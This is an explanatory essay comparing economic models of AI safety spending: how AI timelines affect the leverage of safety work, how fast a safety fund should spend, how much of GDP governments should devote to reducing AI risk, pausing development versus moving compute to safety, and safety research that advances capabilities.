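Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives reasons on the other side, comparing full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Here, leverage means how much good a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right, so a funder still has to multiply it by the probability of that date. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. It probably also means slower progress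 once AI research is automated, which would give funders longer to pay for AI systems to work on safety.

Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is 30 to 50 percent more valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to concentrate power among a few people. At the upper end, someone would need to cut takeover risk by more than 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case.

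Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage if automation comes early in that range, and funders if it comes late, because money takes longer to put to use. The value estimates are very uncertain. Forethought rates the 2045 case well below the 2035 case, mostly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. A reader who disagrees might prefer to prepare for much later dates.

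### How fast a safety fund should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models many of these considerations for a single fund whose goal is for AGI to go well. Each year the fund can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Spending within a year has diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as other people compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount achieves a great deal, and more than that adds little.

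Cook and Corlouer started the fund at $4 billion and assumed that unspent money grows by 20 percent a year at first, falling to 8.5 percent over ten years. This is much faster than ordinary investments grow because it includes money from new donors. Even so, they found that the fund should usually spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital each year. The AI safety community was spending at most 3 percent at the time.

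The best rate depends heavily on the expected date. If safety is hard, the fund should spend about 35 percent a year with a median arrival in 2030 but only about 8 percent with a median in 2040. If safety is easy, the figures are about 25 and 18 percent. The date matters more for a hard problem because of the S-shaped curve. With enough time, a fund can save until it can afford the steep part of the curve, but with a near date it has to spend almost everything soon to have any chance.

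The best spending schedule was moderately better than spending only what the fund earns, usually by 5 to 15 percent. With a median arrival in 2040 and moderate difficulty, it was about 15 percent better than spending 4 percent of capital every year.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if the fund learns AGI's otherwise random arrival date shortly beforehand and can make a last effort. If it has six months' warning and spends 10 percent of its money in that time, its result improves by 36 percent. With a year's warning and 20 percent of its money, its result improves by 56 percent. Surprisingly, the best rate of spending before the warning also went up. The estimated improvements are probably too high if organisations can't expand within a few months.

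If money stays useful after AGI arrives, funders have a reason to spend more slowly. In a simpler model that gives money some value after arrival, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent a year when the median arrival date is some 30 years away, and is about 5 percent when the median is ten years away. These rates are hard to compare directly with Cook and Corlouer's, because the simpler model leaves out growth from new donors and lets the fund choose its spending only once a decade. In both models, the best rate is higher when AGI is expected sooner.

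An extension of Cook and Corlouer's model estimates how much a fund gains from more accurate timelines. It compares two timelines, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A fund that is almost certain of the wrong one, then learns the truth and changes its plans, raises its chance of success by roughly 20 to 40 percent in relative terms. A fund that shifts its probability for the earlier timeline by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing. Research on timelines is therefore most useful to funders who are confident and mistaken, though they may be the least likely to pay for it.

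### How much society should spend

Unlike a safety fund with a fixed budget, a government can choose how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the cost of safety with the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

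In Jones's model, people can spend on safety for a fixed period, and then a one-time extinction risk either happens or doesn't. If *s* is the share of income that people should spend on safety, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by one percent, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by their annual consumption. With *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1 percent and *v* at 180, people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

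The full model starts from a 1 percent risk ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share rises to 16.9 percent if the risk is five years away and falls to 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. None of these results counts future generations.

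Spending 15.8 percent of GDP seems too high given Jones's own inputs. Over ten years, it would cost about $134,000 per person and remove a 0.33 percent chance of death, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. Counting all ten years of costs, the first dollar returns about 40 cents at a 1 percent risk, so the best amount is zero. With the same correction, the best share is about 8 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones notes that the median answers in a large survey of AI researchers were 5 or 10 percent, so people who accept those answers can still defend very large budgets. At a 1 percent risk, the case for safety spending depends on it being more effective than Jones assumed.

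Jones's model may well understate the effect of the small sums spent now. In the model, spending 1 percent of GDP for a year removes only 0.7 percent of the removable risk, but a young field usually gets more from its first billions than from later ones. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended that the United States spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's main funding partner was expected to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. A government could spend ten times that and still be far below the range in which Jones's figures are most doubtful.

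Jones also assumed that the risk arrives on a fixed date. If people spent 15.8 percent of GDP a year but the risk arrived at a random time, after ten years on average, they would remove an average of 52 percent of the removable risk, compared with 67 percent under the fixed date. An early arrival would reduce protection more than an equally late one would increase it, because later spending removes less risk than earlier spending.

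### Buying time as well as knowledge

A government or a leading laboratory can also buy time, by slowing capability research while safety work continues. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two purchases over the same 18-month period as in the racing model. The danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × exp(−*S*)

In the model, *h* is the danger of having the current AI model in use, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later danger. A pause removes the danger from new steps, but the current AI model stays in use and can still cause a catastrophe. If progress slows without stopping, the same steps still happen but more time passes at each level, so the total danger rises unless people use that time to learn more about safety.

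A short pause for safety research lowers the total danger if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*. Here *m* is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is all the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of standing still for a month. At the start of the period, *w* is tiny because the model is still fairly weak. In Gan's example, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, and a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little danger is left to prevent, that a pause raises the total danger.

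All these risk figures are assumptions. The 75 percent is the same figure as in the racing model. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and Gan chose the productivity of that research so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower.

The case for a pause depends on that unmeasured number. If a laboratory moves its capability researchers' compute to safety for the first 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in the example falls to 15 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows capability research enough to delay the end by a year raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Even then, an early pause could help slightly, because compute keeps growing, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster.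 This assumes that fast progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress, which many people would doubt.

Gan also calculated whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In the example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research. At the assumed productivity, removing that much danger takes at least 17 months, even with all the laboratory's compute, which fits within the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the government cannot keep both promises.

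Ord's point about nearsightedness also matters here, because stronger models may be more useful for studying safety, and early findings may not apply to them. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Pausing then instead of at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27. If a government finds it hard to judge the right moment, pausing too early would do little harm compared with the harm that pausing too late could do.

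Reducing the risk of catastrophe does not always require more time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens if a laboratory moves compute from its customers to safety and leaves capability research alone. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent without any delay. The chance falls further, to 51 percent, if the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and lowers that share in steps to 5 percent by about month 15. Under either plan, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the second plan lowers it to 14 percent.

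In the example, early safety work does better because the knowledge it produces protects against all later danger, and because early compute is worth less to customers. Taking the compute from capability research instead of from customers would remove 25 percent more danger per unit of compute, since it also gives safety researchers more time. That advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed. A philanthropist can't reallocate a laboratory's compute, but faces a similar choice between paying researchers and paying for campaigns that might slow development. Slowing development is worth less if the researchers are likely to be less effective.

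### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which started the current investment boom. Critics of safety funding argue that work like this makes transformative AI arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it.

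For an ordinary grant, the loss of time is probably small. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on capability research and $2 billion on safety, both rough guesses. A $1 million safety grant then adds the equivalent of about four hours of the whole safety field's work. If all of it also counted as capability research, it would bring arrival forward by about five minutes. Safety research would have to advance capabilities more than 50 times as much per dollar as ordinary capability research before the safety field lost more work than it gained.

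A few ideas may have passed that threshold, since a method that attracts billions of dollars of investment can have an effect far out of proportion to its cost. If such an idea brings arrival a month closer, it has to do more for safety than a month of the whole field's work to be worthwhile. Its supporters could reply that safety methods only help if companies use them, and that companies only adopt them widely if they also improve products. They could add that somebody else would soon have found the same idea, but then they can also claim less credit for its safety benefits.

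Gan treats such spillovers as a problem of planning without enough information. In versions of the model without them, a government that fixes the shares of compute in advance does almost as well as one that knows exactly how safety research works. If safety research also advances capabilities, the laboratory finishes sooner and customers lose less, so the government could have required more safety work for the same loss to customers. Because it doesn't foresee this, the chance of catastrophe is up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary in the main case. This reply to the critics works for a government that can control how a laboratory uses its compute. A donor who pays for safety research has no such control and can only choose projects that seem unlikely to help capabilities, which may be hard to identify in advance.
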